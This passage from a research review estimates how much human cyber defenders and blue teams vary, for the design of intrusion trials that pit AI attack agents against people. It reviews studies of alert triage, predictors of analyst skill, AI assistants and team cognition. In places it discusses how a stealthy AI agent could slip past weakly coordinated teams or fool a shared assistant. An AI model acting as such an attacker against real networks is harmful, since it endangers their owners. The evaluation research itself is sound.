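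When real attacks are rare, differences in skill between analysts also produce larger differences in precision. Suppose two analysts both have a hit rate of 80%, but one wrongly accepts 10% of harmless alerts and the other 30%. With equal numbers of real and harmless alerts, their precision is 89% and 73%, a gap of 16 points. If only 14% of alerts are real, it is 57% and 30%, a gap of 26 points. This is probably one reason the standard deviation of precision was 12 points in the first group and 27 in the second. An evaluator who compares defenders by precision will therefore find a larger spread against a quiet agent than against a noisy one, even if the same people perform equally well against both.

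Overall accuracy has a different weakness because it can be high even when an analyst misses every attack. In the group where 86% of alerts were false alarms, the average participant classified 76% of alerts correctly, but someone who dismissed every alert without reading it would have scored 86%. Reporting hit rate and false alarm rate together avoids both problems.

### First-level analysts in a working SOC

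The 2023 Eindhoven study by Kersten and colleagues recruited ten working analysts, all interns from a university security programme who had just joined the SOC. Each judged 80 alerts in batches of 20, drawn from a pool that combined 178 alerts from a customer's network with 22 that the researchers had produced by injecting recorded attacks. Senior analysts expected each alert to take about ten minutes, whereas participants in Cry Wolf spent an average of 16 to 21 seconds per alert.

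The first five analysts learned the routine of 13 checks, and the next five received only the SOC's usual training. A second-level analyst wrote the answer key, which took so long that it covered only 50 alerts. As a result, each analyst's score is based on 20 judgements.

The group with the routine judged 92% of alerts correctly, and the group without it 82%. Both groups judged 95% of harmless alerts correctly, so the whole difference came from real attacks, where the group with the routine identified 89% and the other group 66%. The odds of a correct answer were 2.7 times as high with the routine. Because the researchers assigned interns to the groups by date of arrival and not at random, some of the difference may come from the interns themselves.

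In the group without the routine, the five analysts recognised 9 of 11, 4 of 8, 8 of 9, 5 of 8 and 3 of 8 real alerts, a range of 38% to 89%. The standard deviation is 21 percentage points, but with so few alerts, chance alone would produce about 16. Five equally skilled analysts would show a spread at least this wide roughly one time in eight. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of about 14 points for real differences in skill, though with only five analysts the true figure could be zero or twice as high.

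Kersten and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy among the ten analysts (p = 0.365) and then left the individual analyst out of their main model. This was reasonable for their purpose. But with 20 judgements per analyst, the test would miss all but very large differences, so the result isn't evidence that the analysts were equally good.

The paper's introduction nonetheless warns that unstructured work can lead to "large differences in accuracy" between first-level analysts, citing a 2014 book chapter by Yen and colleagues and a 2015 paper by Zhong and colleagues. According to Roden, Zhong's team studied how 30 professionals and doctoral students worked. Kersten and colleagues summarize that paper as finding that analysts used different strategies to explore data and form hypotheses. The think-aloud study found the same, but analysts who work differently can still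 reach the same answer, so these findings do little to establish how much their accuracy differs.

Among analysts without the routine, Cohen's kappa between pairs was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since they escalated only about 12% of alerts, this kappa means that two analysts gave the same answer on nearly nine alerts out of ten, mostly because both dismissed the alert. But when one escalated an alert, the other did so only about half the time. Whether a suspicious alert reached the second level therefore depended heavily on which analyst handled it, even among interns with the same education and training.

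Analysts can disagree in this way even if neither is better than the other, since two people with identical hit rates may miss different attacks. Some of the disagreement is agent-by-defender interaction or noise, and only a lasting difference in average performance counts towards the defender effect.

The routine may have made the analysts more alike. The hit rates of those who used it ranged only from 82% to 100%, and the standard deviation of 7 points was smaller than chance alone would usually produce. If so, an evaluator could reduce the variance between defenders with a few hours of shared training. However, the kappa of 0.52 in this group was not significantly higher than in the other group. With only five analysts, all scoring high, there was also little room for differences to appear.

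The 2025 study plots each analyst's path separately but does not score their answers. It also appears to use the same 200 alerts, so it mainly adds detail to the earlier results rather than independently supporting them. Four new analysts took part in its second part, using a tool that set out the stages of the routine and fetched some of the information automatically. They looked at related alerts in every investigation of a real attack, compared with half of such investigations in the first part, and the median number of steps fell from 8 to 5.5. It is unknown whether they also made more correct decisions.

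### Experts, novices and students

*Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015) is the best-known comparison of experts and novices. People with and without a security background watched events in a simple simulated network and judged which were malicious and whether the whole sequence was an attack. Roden describes 20-event scenarios, such as defacing a website or stealing confidential data, with a new event every ten seconds.

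Participants with more knowledge detected more of the malicious events and misjudged fewer of the harmless ones. An analyst can raise the hit rate by escalating more alerts, but this also produces more false alarms. Doing better on both measures requires distinguishing malicious events from harmless ones more accurately.

According to Layman and Roden's summary of the results, knowing the particular network mattered more for accurate decisions than knowing about security in general. Goodall and colleagues (2009), in *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection*, similarly concluded from interviews and observation that analysts need networking expertise but rely heavily on familiarity with their own systems, which they acquire on the job. Professionals lack that familiarity when they first enter a cyber range, so they may perform less well than they do at work, and the gap between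 them and students may be smaller than their years of experience suggest.

How well students can stand in for professionals depends on the job. Newly hired first-level analysts are often students. The Eindhoven SOC recruits two to nine interns every semester, and Kersten and colleagues say competing SOCs in the region do much the same. Interns with three months of experience in the work therefore seem a fair substitute for such staff. The Cry Wolf participants are a weaker substitute. Forty-one of the 52 people Roden recruited came from two university classes, one of them on web page development, and only ten answered at least five of seven basic networking questions correctly. Neither group provides much evidence about more senior analysts.

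Students are probably better for studying how mistakes arise than for estimating the size of the defender effect. Professionals should differ less than students because employers select their staff. But a SOC mixes beginners with people who have ten years' experience, so its analysts should differ more than interns from a single programme. It isn't clear which influence is larger.

The table gives the spread in hit rates and the reliability after subtracting chance.

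| Participants | Task | Mean hit rate | Spread | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people, mostly students (Layman and Roden, 50% false) | 50 login alerts, 25 real | 78% | SD 19 points, range 31–100% | About 0.8 |
| 26 people, mostly students (Layman and Roden, 86% false) | 50 login alerts, 7 real | 69% | SD 25 points, range 29–100% | About 0.5, and sensitive to the answer key |
| 5 SOC interns without the routine (Kersten and colleagues) | 80 network alerts, 20 scored, 8–11 of them real | 66% | SD 21 points, range 38–89% | About 0.4, very uncertain |
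| 5 SOC interns with the routine (Kersten and colleagues) | Same alerts | 89% | SD 7 points, range 82–100% | No spread beyond chance |

The first row is the most reliable, and it suggests a real standard deviation of about 17 points among novices. An analyst one standard deviation below the average has a hit rate of 61%, and one the same distance above it has a hit rate of 95%. If an AI agent in an intrusion trial causes a single alert, the first analyst would miss it 39% of the time and the second 5%. If it causes three alerts and the analyst judges each independently, the first would miss all three only 6% of the time, so the difference between the two nearly disappears. But mistakes tend to repeat. For example, an analyst who believes that JA3 alerts never matter will dismiss the third as readily as the first.

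## What predicts a defender's performance, and how well

If evaluators knew each defender's skill in advance, they could test every agent against defenders of similar strength. They might judge skill from years of experience, certificates, test scores or a practice task. Researchers usually report how well such a predictor works as a correlation, r, which is 0 when it has no straight-line relationship with performance and 1 or −1 when it determines performance exactly.

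A predictor whose correlation with performance is r accounts for r² of the variance between defenders, leaving 1 − r². The standard deviation falls more slowly, to √(1 − r²) of its original size. The table applies this to the Cry Wolf experiment, where hit rates among the mostly student participants had a standard deviation of about 17 points.

| Correlation | Variance left | Standard deviation left | 17 points become |
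|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 14.7 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 12.1 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 7.4 |

The gain in a trial is even smaller, because a predictor of average skill doesn't reduce interaction variance or noise. Suppose the variance of the defender effects, D, is 16, and the interaction variance I and the averaged noise E/m are 4 each. If each agent faces different teams, a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 cuts D to 12 and the sum of the three from 24 to 20. Recruiting six teams per agent instead of five would help just as much. If the same teams face both agents, D cancels out of the comparison, so the predictor doesn't help.

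This calculation needs the correlation between the predictor and results in the trial itself, but most published correlations are with course grades or supervisors' opinions. They also describe individuals, whereas a team's result depends partly on how its members work together.

### Experience and certifications

Years of experience can be a poor guide to a defender's performance. *Assessing Performance in an Innovative Cybersecurity Pilot Course* (Gallagher, 2016) evaluated a six-month US Defense Department course for about 20 people, nearly all of them new to cybersecurity. They worked in small teams on practical problems such as removing malware and writing exploits, then took a hands-on test and the exam for a certificate in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). The comparison group was 18 military cyber staff, most with five or six years of related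 experience. The students performed as well as the experienced staff, and in some cases better.

The hands-on test favoured the students somewhat, because the evaluators based it on the problems set in the course and used the course's instructors as their experts. The experienced staff were also not a random sample. The comparison shows that recent intensive training can make up for having several fewer years on the job, at least on tasks close to the training, but not how much experience matters among people with the same training.

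Silva, Emmanuel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, studied novice and professional teams in Tracer FIRE, a training game about security incidents. They recorded where the players looked, their brain activity and their actions on the computer, and gave them psychological tests. *Measuring Expert and Novice Performance Within Computer Security Incident Response Teams* reports preliminary findings from two pilot studies, which were mainly intended to develop the method. Cole (2021), in *Investigating Cyber Performance*, summarises the work as showing that experts used more network tools than novices. This is a difference in working habits, so an evaluator would still need to know how much better the experts defended.

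Years of experience also don't show what kind of work a defender did, and knowing one employer's network may help little on a new cyber range.

There is very little direct evidence on whether certifications predict a defender's performance. Researchers tend to use certification exams as the outcome to be predicted, as Gallagher did, and not as a predictor of later work. Waage and Morris (2015) describe another example in *Cyber Aptitude Assessment*. The security training company SANS gave its own test of aptitude and skills to fewer than 20 soldiers and later to about 40. Those who scored higher tended to do better in the exam for SANS's incident-handling certificate. Waage and Morris had only limited data from SANS, and they say it is unclear whether its exams measure aptitude or acquired knowledge. Neither study tested whether people with a certificate catch intruders sooner.

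A certificate may still help exclude people who lack the basics. But if every recruit holds the same one, it can't explain any of the remaining differences in their performance.

The closest thing to a test of credentials comes from programming. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) counted developers as having security experience if they had, for example, a certificate, relevant education or a job at a security company. Their odds of a higher score for secure code were 0.75 times those of other developers (95% interval 0.55 to 1.01). The study therefore found no visible advantage from security experience, but writing secure code differs from monitoring a network, and the broad yes-or-no category groups together people with very different experience.

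### Tests of knowledge and aptitude

The US armed forces have far more data on their Cyber Test, a short multiple-choice test of knowledge about computers and networks. *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test* (Trippe, Jose and colleagues, 2016), which uses the test's earlier name, covers 1,805 Army trainees in one specialty and 314 in another who took the test in their first week. Scores correlated with final course grades at 0.41 in the first group and 0.46 in the second, although grades were available for only 524 and 159 trainees. A correlation of 0.41 leaves 83% of the variance in grades unexplained.

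The trainees also rated each other's work on tasks such as setting up networks and troubleshooting. Test scores correlated with these ratings at 0.33 in the first group and 0.15 in the second (not statistically significant). The ratings were noisy, with a reliability of 0.53 in the first group, which lowers their correlation with any predictor. If the first group's ratings had been perfectly reliable, the correlation would have been an estimated 0.45 (0.33 divided by the square root of 0.53).

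Neither specialty was mainly about defending networks. Trippe and colleagues identify the second as nodal network systems operator-maintainer, a job that involves configuring and maintaining communications equipment. Waage and Morris call it "Cyber Network Defender", which makes the validation look much more relevant to defence than those duties suggest. The published correlations show that the Cyber Test predicts success in technical training, but not whether it predicts performance in live defence.

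The same is true of the Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment (CATA), which the University of Maryland helped to develop. It measures abilities such as working memory, finding rules, spotting anomalies and staying alert, and requires no knowledge of computer security. According to *U.S. DoD Identified Elite Cyber Talent With 95%+ Accuracy* (2021), a press release in My TechDecisions, the test correctly classified 97% of the top performers on an Air Force course and distinguished highly skilled from untrained personnel with 84% accuracy.

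Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The first is a hit rate without a false alarm rate, so a test that labelled everyone a top performer would score 100%. The second comes from separating two extreme groups, which is much easier than ranking the people in one SOC. The seller issued the press release, and the outcomes it reports are course results or existing skill levels, not success against a live attacker.

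The Swedish armed forces use a written test to choose conscripts for cyber training. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) compares the test results with the course scores of the 27 conscripts who finished the first year of training. The overall correlation was 0.52. It was highest, at 0.61, for the part that tests abilities such as reasoning and mathematics, and only 0.12 for the part on computer knowledge. With 27 people, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 0.30 to 0.80 for ability and from −0.27 to 0.48 for knowledge, so the knowledge part could be nearly useless or about as good as the American test.

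The Swedish researchers suspect that their outcome favoured the ability part, because academic courses depend heavily on general intelligence. They suggest that knowledge might better predict performance in cyber security exercises, but they had no exercise results to check this. An evaluator of AI agents would most want to see such results.

Supervisors' ratings are at least based on people's work, though supervisors may also reward qualities that matter little during an intrusion, such as being pleasant to work with. The Swedish paper reviews a 2019 study by Dreibelbis of 139 people in various cybersecurity jobs. Their ratings correlated with an orientation towards learning (0.32), conscientiousness (0.30), problem-solving (0.29) and detecting errors (0.23), but not significantly with technical knowledge. Even the strongest of these predictors leaves about 90% of the variance in ratings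 unexplained.

General mental ability has been a better predictor in research on other occupations. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, cited in the same review, put its correlation with job performance at 0.51. General mental ability also seems to account for much of what specialised tests measure. *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test* (2014), the original validation of the Cyber Test, found a correlation of 0.64 between test scores and military students' grades, compared with 0.73 for the general test that all American recruits take. Using both tests raised the correlation by only 0.05, according to the Swedish review.

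### Why selection lowers the correlation

The Swedish forces also give conscripts a general ability test, and among the 27 who finished cyber training, its correlation with course scores was only 0.22. The forces had admitted only people who did very well on the test, so the conscripts differed little in general ability, and effort, interest and luck accounted for more of the difference in their course scores. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that general ability hardly matters.

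Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of test scores in the whole population divided by the standard deviation in the selected group, then the estimated correlation in the whole population is

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Scores varied 2.25 times as much in the conscript population as among the 27, so the estimated correlation for that population is 0.22 × 2.25 / √(1 − 0.048 + 0.245) = 0.45. This raises the share of variance explained from 5% to 20%. A similar correction, applied to several tests at once, raised the American Cyber Test's correlations with grades from 0.41 to 0.49 and from 0.46 to 0.62. Both corrections assume that the relationship is the same throughout the population. The formula used for the 0.45 estimate also assumes that the forces selected people only on this test, but they considered interests,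 physical fitness and psychological assessments too.

An evaluator should use the correlation that fits the people who will defend the range. The corrected figure applies to unscreened members of the public. If the defenders are analysts from a SOC that hires carefully, the uncorrected figure is closer, and the corrected one would overstate how well their performance can be predicted.

Selecting people on a test also reduces the spread in their performance, but only the part that the test predicts. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with hit rates in an unselected group, where hit rates have a standard deviation of 17 points. Among people with the same score, the standard deviation is 14.7 points. Now suppose a SOC hires only high scorers, which halves the standard deviation of test scores among its staff. The correlation falls to 0.28 and the standard deviation of their hit rates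 to 15.3 points. Testing the staff again and adjusting for their scores would reduce that only to 14.7 points, because the employer already used most of the test's information in hiring.

### Attention and situation awareness

Cole reports much higher correlations, from a study of 16 people at Purdue University. All had worked with intrusion-detection software for one to ten years. Cole describes them as actual network analysts, but the recruitment emails went to students and professors as well as IT staff, and seven participants were 25 or younger. They judged 40 alerts in a US Air Force simulator, with tools for looking up attack signatures, network addresses and packet contents. Their accuracy averaged 69% and ranged from 38% to 95%.

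The participants also did short computer tasks that measured general attention and memory. Two of the measures were orienting, the time a person takes to move attention to another part of the screen, and switching, the time a person takes to respond when the rule of a task changes. The correlation with accuracy was −0.65 for orienting and −0.62 for switching, so people who were faster on these measures tended to judge more alerts correctly. A standard memory test with strings of digits did not predict accuracy. Together, orienting and switching explained 60% of the variance in accuracy, or 54% after an adjustment for fitting two predictors to only 15 people.

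That result probably would not hold in a trial. If it did, two brief tests would remove about half of the between-defender variance, more than any other predictor here. But with only 16 people, the 95% interval for the orienting correlation runs from about −0.23 to −0.87. Cole also measured nine aspects of attention and memory and modelled only those with strong correlations, which favours measures whose correlations were inflated by chance.

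The larger problem is that accuracy depended almost entirely on how many harmless alerts a person dismissed, because only two of the 40 alerts were real attacks. The published ranges imply that one participant dismissed all 40 alerts, missed both attacks and scored 95%, and that nobody scored higher. Orienting and switching therefore predicted how rarely people raised false alarms. Two real alerts per person give little evidence about whether they also predict catching an intruder. Hit rates were related to a different measure, alertness to warning signals (rank correlation −0.52), but Cole says confirming this would take more data.

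A defender can be quick and attentive and still misunderstand the attack. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory measured it at a regional college competition in which student teams defend networks. *Situational Awareness as a Measure of Performance in Cyber Security Collaborative Work* reports only a weak correlation between their measure and the competition score.

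A competition score is closer to live defence than any course grade, so the weak result deserves some attention. But the study was a proof of concept, and the score covers more than detecting intruders. Situation awareness is also hard to use as a predictor when planning a trial, because an evaluator can measure it only once the defenders are already dealing with a situation.

### Work samples on a range

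A work sample is a short version of the job itself. Schmidt and Hunter's summary found it to be the best single predictor of job performance, with a correlation of 0.54. For a defender, it could be a set of recorded alerts or a small intrusion on a cyber range. Waage and Morris recommend such a test for choosing soldiers, with a red team as the opponent, but give no results. The Swedish forces used a practical test alongside the written one, but the published validation covers only the written test.

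When no correlation has been measured, a test's reliability still sets an upper limit on how well its score can predict performance. Reliability equals the square of the correlation between the test score and the lasting skill behind it. In the earlier example, ten analysts each judged 20 real alerts and reliability was 0.53, so the score would leave 47% of the variance in skill at judging such alerts unexplained. With 80 real alerts, reliability would be 0.82 and 18% would be unexplained. But at the ten minutes per alert that senior analysts in Eindhoven expected, 80 real alerts would take more than 13 hours, and the harmless alerts mixed in with them would take even longer.

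Stopping an intruder also takes more than skill at judging alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that this skill has a correlation of 0.6 with how quickly someone contains a live attack. The correlation between the 20-alert test and containment speed would then be √0.53 × 0.6 = 0.44, which leaves 81% of the variance in speed unexplained. A longer test would reduce that share, but even a perfect measure of alert judgement would leave 64% unexplained. Using a live intrusion as the pretest would cover more of the job, but it would cost about as much as a run of the trial and teach the defenders what to expect.

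### AI assistants

Defenders now often work with AI, so their tools may predict their results as well as their own abilities do. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests which information to look at for a particular alert, such as packet counts or message contents. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack but doesn't recommend an answer. Thirteen non-experts classified network events with and without it. When it made all its suggestions at the start, their accuracy rose by 21.1% and they took 24% less time. A version that exchanged suggestions with the user over several rounds gave mixed results.

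The events came from public datasets and the assistant had learned from simulated analysts, so its value in a working SOC is uncertain. The study also shows only that the average novice improved. For an intrusion trial, researchers would also need to compare the gains of strong and weak defenders to learn whether an assistant makes them more alike.

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), an AI assistant from Microsoft raised administrators' accuracy by 34.5% and cut their time by 29.8%. The estimated effects were larger for less experienced people, which would narrow the spread in performance. However, the administrators were doing set tasks rather than fighting off an intruder, and AI has improved so much since 2024 that the size of the effect is probably out of date.

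How much a language model narrows the gap between more and less skilled people may also depend on the time they have. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) compared students with more and less technical experience on data science exercises. In a short timed exercise without a language model, the more experienced students did significantly better than the less experienced ones. The difference was no longer significant when students had a model, though it may not have disappeared. On homework with ample time, the more experienced students seemed to benefit more from the model. A trial that lasts several days may therefore not show the narrowing seen in a one-hour experiment.

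The spread can also grow if stronger teams adopt AI first. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, counted the AI agents in its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had a registered agent, as did 33 of the top 100. That is 68% of the top 25, but 21% of the teams ranked from 26th to 100th. The agents may have helped teams reach the top 25, or good teams may have been quicker to use them, and Hack The Box doesn't claim to know which.

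At the company's NeuroGrid competition in November 2025, teams with and without AI worked on the same 36 challenges. Teams with AI solved them at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. This suggests that AI helps weaker teams more, but part of the drop may come from the limited number of challenges, since no team could solve 3.2 times as many as a human-only team that solved more than 11. The teams also chose whether to enter with AI, and solving hacking challenges differs from defending a network.

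Skill with AI is becoming a separate predictor of performance. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), people who knew a lot about AI but little about competition challenges achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate knowledge of the challenges but little knowledge of AI solved few of them. An evaluator who asks only about security experience would wrongly expect the second group to do better.

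Whether AI narrows or widens the spread in a trial thus depends largely on who has it. The two novices from the Cry Wolf results, one standard deviation below and above the average, have hit rates of 61% and 95%. Suppose an assistant lets its user catch half of the attacks they would otherwise miss. If both novices have it, their hit rates rise to 80.5% and 97.5%, and the gap halves from 34 points to 17. If only the stronger one has it, the gap grows to 36.5 points. Two analysts who both have a hit rate of 78% would end up 11 points apart if only one of them had the assistant.

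Giving every defender the same assistant would remove differences in access, though not in how well people use it. It could also lead them to make the same mistakes, because analysts who trust it may all dismiss the attacks it misjudges. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) allows for this by separately examining how analysts handle emails that the AI judged correctly and incorrectly. In an intrusion trial, an AI attack agent that fooled the shared assistant would do well against every team, including teams whose members would have caught it on their own.

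## Why teams of similar people perform differently

Even a perfect measure of every analyst's skill would not fully predict how a blue team performs, because different analysts often see different traces of the same intrusion. Suppose two teams each have three analysts with the same hit rate. Analysts on the first team tell each other about odd events they can't explain, while those on the second close such events without mentioning them. The teams will do about equally well against an attack that any single analyst can recognise, but one that makes sense only when someone combines all three analysts' observations will probably get past the second team.

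### Common knowledge and interaction

Psychologists use the term "team cognition" for the thinking a team does as a unit, such as reaching a decision or learning from a mistake. There are two main accounts of it.

According to the older account, a team works well when its members understand the task and the situation in the same way. Psychologists call this a shared mental model. The idea came from watching expert teams, whose members can often coordinate without talking. If one analyst disconnects a server, a colleague with the same mental model already knows which services will stop working and warns the people who use them. In *Training the Cyber Defensive Line*, an article from the US defence research centre Lincoln Laboratory, Lee Rossey compares a good blue team to a football team in which each player has a role and everyone has read the playbook.

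The comparison also suggests the main objection, that players in different positions don't need to know the same things. A team would gain little from having both a malware specialist and a network engineer if their knowledge were identical. A related idea, transactive memory, requires only that members know who knows what, so they can ask the right person.

The newer account, interactive team cognition, comes from the psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues. *Information Pooling Bias in Collaborative Cyber Forensics* (Rajivan, 2014), a dissertation Cooke supervised at Arizona State University, describes team cognition in this theory as an activity rather than a stock of knowledge. The thinking happens in members' exchanges with each other, so researchers have to study the whole team while it works.

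The two accounts imply different training. Under the first, members learn each other's jobs, while under the second, trainers disrupt the team's routine so that it has to find new ways to coordinate. If shared knowledge matters more, an evaluator could identify a weak team before a trial by having members answer questionnaires separately. If interaction matters more, the evaluator has to watch the team at work.

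*Building Task Teams for Incident Response* (Balkan, 2025) tested whether a short briefing could create a shared mental model in a team. The members of both teams in the study knew each other but did not respond to incidents together every day. One team received 15 minutes of instruction on each other's roles and on strategy, while the other received ordinary security training. The briefing did not significantly improve how similar or how accurate the members' understanding was. The study had only one team per condition, so it could have missed a real benefit, but it gives evaluators no reason to expect that a short briefing will make blue teams alike.

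### One attack, three analysts

For the dissertation experiment, Rajivan wrote reports of fictional attacks and divided them among three analysts, each responsible for a different part of a network. One of these attacks takes 26 minutes.

At 9:34, a manager's desktop slows down after she downloads an email attachment called "stuxcom". Antivirus software later quarantines the file. Only the first analyst has this report.

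Only the second analyst knows that at 9:45 the same desktop copies "stuxcom" to an internal server its user has no permission to access, that the program opens port 4522 (a numbered channel for network connections), and that someone detects and closes the port.

Only the third analyst sees what happens at 10:00, when the internal server connects to the main database server through port 4522, crashes its login service by sending it too much data and gains administrator rights.

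Viewed separately, the first two events look like minor problems that someone has already fixed. The third is clearly serious, but the analyst who sees it doesn't know how the attacker reached the internal server. That analyst might clean up the database server and leave the attacker's other footholds in place. An analyst who reads the reports together can see the whole route from the email to the database and all three machines that need attention.

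The analysts can find this route by comparing details. The first and second reports share a file name and the desktop's address. The second and third share the internal server's address and the port number. The first and third share no such details, so their analysts have almost no way to connect them if the second analyst doesn't mention the file transfer, or reports only "an unauthorised transfer" without the file name and addresses.

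Small differences in communication therefore have large effects. Suppose three analysts each have one clue, each independently describes it in enough detail 90% of the time, and the team always makes the connection when it has all three. The team then reconstructs the attack 73% of the time (0.9³). If each analyst describes the clue well enough only 60% of the time, the team succeeds 22% of the time (0.6³), even if its members are just as good at judging alerts.

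### Teams discuss what everyone already knows

Since the 1980s, social psychologists have found that groups spend much of their time discussing information that most members already have, and neglect what only one member knows. Rajivan tested whether this information pooling bias also affects people looking for cyberattacks.

Rajivan recruited thirty teams of three around the university and taught them the basics of networks and attacks. Each participant received eight reports. Four described attacks that at least one teammate also had a report on, two were clues to large-scale attacks like the one above, and two were unrelated to anything else. Participants read for 10 minutes, discussed for 25 and then reported the large-scale attacks they had found.

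In the first round, 63% of mentions were of attacks that several members knew about, and 16% were of unique clues. Part of this gap was inevitable because half of each team's 24 reports described these commonly known attacks and a quarter were unique clues. But even per report, the commonly known attacks were mentioned about twice as often on average. Teams that spent more of their discussion on unique clues tended to find more attacks (r = 0.38).

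In the second round, ten teams kept using slides, ten used a wiki and ten used a visual tool that Rajivan designed. The tool drew lines between related reports and faded out those that the team had already discussed at length. On average, teams with slides found 1.8 unique clues, teams with the wiki found 0.8 and teams with the visual tool found 3.7. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of commonly known attacks they found.

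This may overstate what such a tool could do in a SOC. Rajivan had used the scenario to enter the connections between reports by hand, so the lines on the screen revealed much of the answer. Software in a real SOC would have to find the connections itself and would draw some false ones. Evidence on other displays is also limited. In a doctoral thesis, Ask compared three-dimensional mixed-reality displays of network attacks with flat ones and found signs that the mixed-reality displays improve communication and awareness in pairs of defenders. The effect on the defenders' decisions is unclear.

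The experiment provides good evidence that teams neglect unique clues, but much weaker evidence that some teams are consistently better than others. In the first round, teams found an average of 11.3 out of 18 items, with a standard deviation of 2.05. If every team had the same 63% chance of finding each item, independently, chance alone would also produce a standard deviation of about 2.05. This estimate of the effect of chance is approximate, partly because a team that connects one clue in a chain is likely to connect the rest. Still, results from a single round cannot show that any of the spread reflects lasting differences between teams.

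### Distinct roles and hard alerts

*Effects of Teamwork versus Group Work on Signal Detection in Cyber Defense* (Rajivan, Champion and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier experiment from the same laboratory on when cooperation helps. It compared three-person "teams" with three-person "groups" in CyberCog, a simplified simulator that requires no knowledge of security. Participants classified 225 alerts as suspicious or harmless in two half-hour sessions, or one alert every 16 seconds among the three of them. They could pass an unfamiliar alert to a teammate or look up how to analyse it.

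Teams and groups did equally well on easy alerts, but teams did significantly better on hard ones. This makes sense because handing over an alert takes time, which is worth spending only when a colleague is more likely to judge it correctly. The kind of attack can therefore determine whether differences in teamwork affect the results at all. An AI agent that triggers obvious alerts might do equally badly against well-coordinated and poorly coordinated teams, whereas a stealthier agent would do better against the poorly coordinated ones.

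The reason the teams did better is less clear. *Network Defense and Team Cognition* (Bradbury, 2016), another thesis supervised by Cooke, says that each member of a team had a specific role, while all members of a group had the same one. Rajivan's dissertation instead says that the researchers encouraged participants to work either individually or as a team, and rewarded them for doing so. If rewards and roles both differed, the experiment can't separate their effects, and team members may have shared more just because they were rewarded for it.

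Rewards could matter in real SOCs too. Rajivan reports from surveys and interviews that employers often base bonuses and promotions on the number of serious attacks an analyst personally detects, which discourages analysts from sharing what they know. Many SOC "teams" are therefore loose collections of individuals. If an evaluator recruits one of these teams as a blue team, its members may have worked side by side for years but have little practice working together.

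In the laboratory's computer simulation of cooperation, simulated analysts who looked for partners with different abilities solved more alerts than those who looked for similar partners. But the researchers wrote the rules for how these analysts learned and helped each other, so the simulation mainly shows that specialisation could help under those rules.

### Seven teams against the same scripted attacks

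Bradbury's thesis comes closer to an intrusion trial. Seven teams of three computer science students with security experience defended a fictional company's network in DEXTAR, a realistic test environment. One member looked after the web server and wrote the team's report, another looked after the administrative machines, and the third the sales machines.

Every team faced the same four scripted attacks and had 30 minutes for each. The first was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic until it stops responding. The second inserted malicious commands into a database to steal customers' financial details. The third used deception to gain access to an office computer and send out company secrets. The fourth repeated the first.

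For each attack, a team received one point for recognising the threat and one for resolving it. Bradbury divided the points by the time taken in seconds and multiplied the result by 10,000. Teams could also earn a bonus of five by noticing a warning about the third attack.

| Team | Threats recognised | Threats resolved | Bonus | Total minutes | Total score | Score on last attack | Score on the rest |
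|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 97 | 29.85 | 13.48 | 16.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 20.52 | 9.97 | 10.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 120 | 22.44 | 11.07 | 11.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 118 | 21.91 | 11.27 | 10.64 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 122 | 21.60 | 11.21 | 10.39 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 125 | 21.56 | 10.53 | 11.03 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 83 | 74.99 | 64.10 | 10.89 |

Team 7 earned 64 of its 75 points on the last attack, which it reported after 312 seconds. Its total makes it appear more than three times as good as most of the other teams, but it came fourth on the other three attacks. Its members told Bradbury they had been in a hurry to finish. They had also seen the same attack earlier in the session.

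The scoring formula rewards speed so heavily that Team 1 came second without resolving a single threat, while Team 6 resolved two and came sixth. Bradbury divided the teams at the median score and found that the top three scored significantly higher than the bottom four (p = 0.03). The split guaranteed this result, because any seven different scores divided this way give the same p-value. Bradbury acknowledged that the result was to be expected from a median split.

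The second and third attacks are weak evidence about skill because the network lost or delayed so much data that traces of them usually appeared on the defenders' screens only after the 30 minutes were over. Team 1 still recognised the second attack, but no team recognised the third.

All seven teams recognised the two remaining attacks, both denial-of-service. Teams 3, 6 and 7 resolved both, Teams 1 and 2 resolved neither, and Teams 4 and 5 failed to resolve the first but resolved the second. This pattern fits teams that differ in lasting ways and also learn from practice, but it could easily arise by chance with only seven teams and two results each. It is also unclear how similar the teams were to begin with, because a software fault destroyed the background data for all but one of them.

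### What predicts success in student competitions

Competitions offer larger teams and longer attacks. *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition* (Buchler et al., 2018) studied the 2017 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Eight teams of eight students spent two days defending the network of a fictional technology company against a human red team, which followed a playbook of goals.

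The organisers gave each team five scores. A program regularly checked whether the company's services were running. Judges marked business tasks that arrived during the exercise, such as writing a policy document, and the company's "chief executive" ranked the team leaders. Teams also earned credit for thorough incident reports and lost points when the red team reached a goal. For example, a team lost 250 points if the red team stole one particular file from the mail server.

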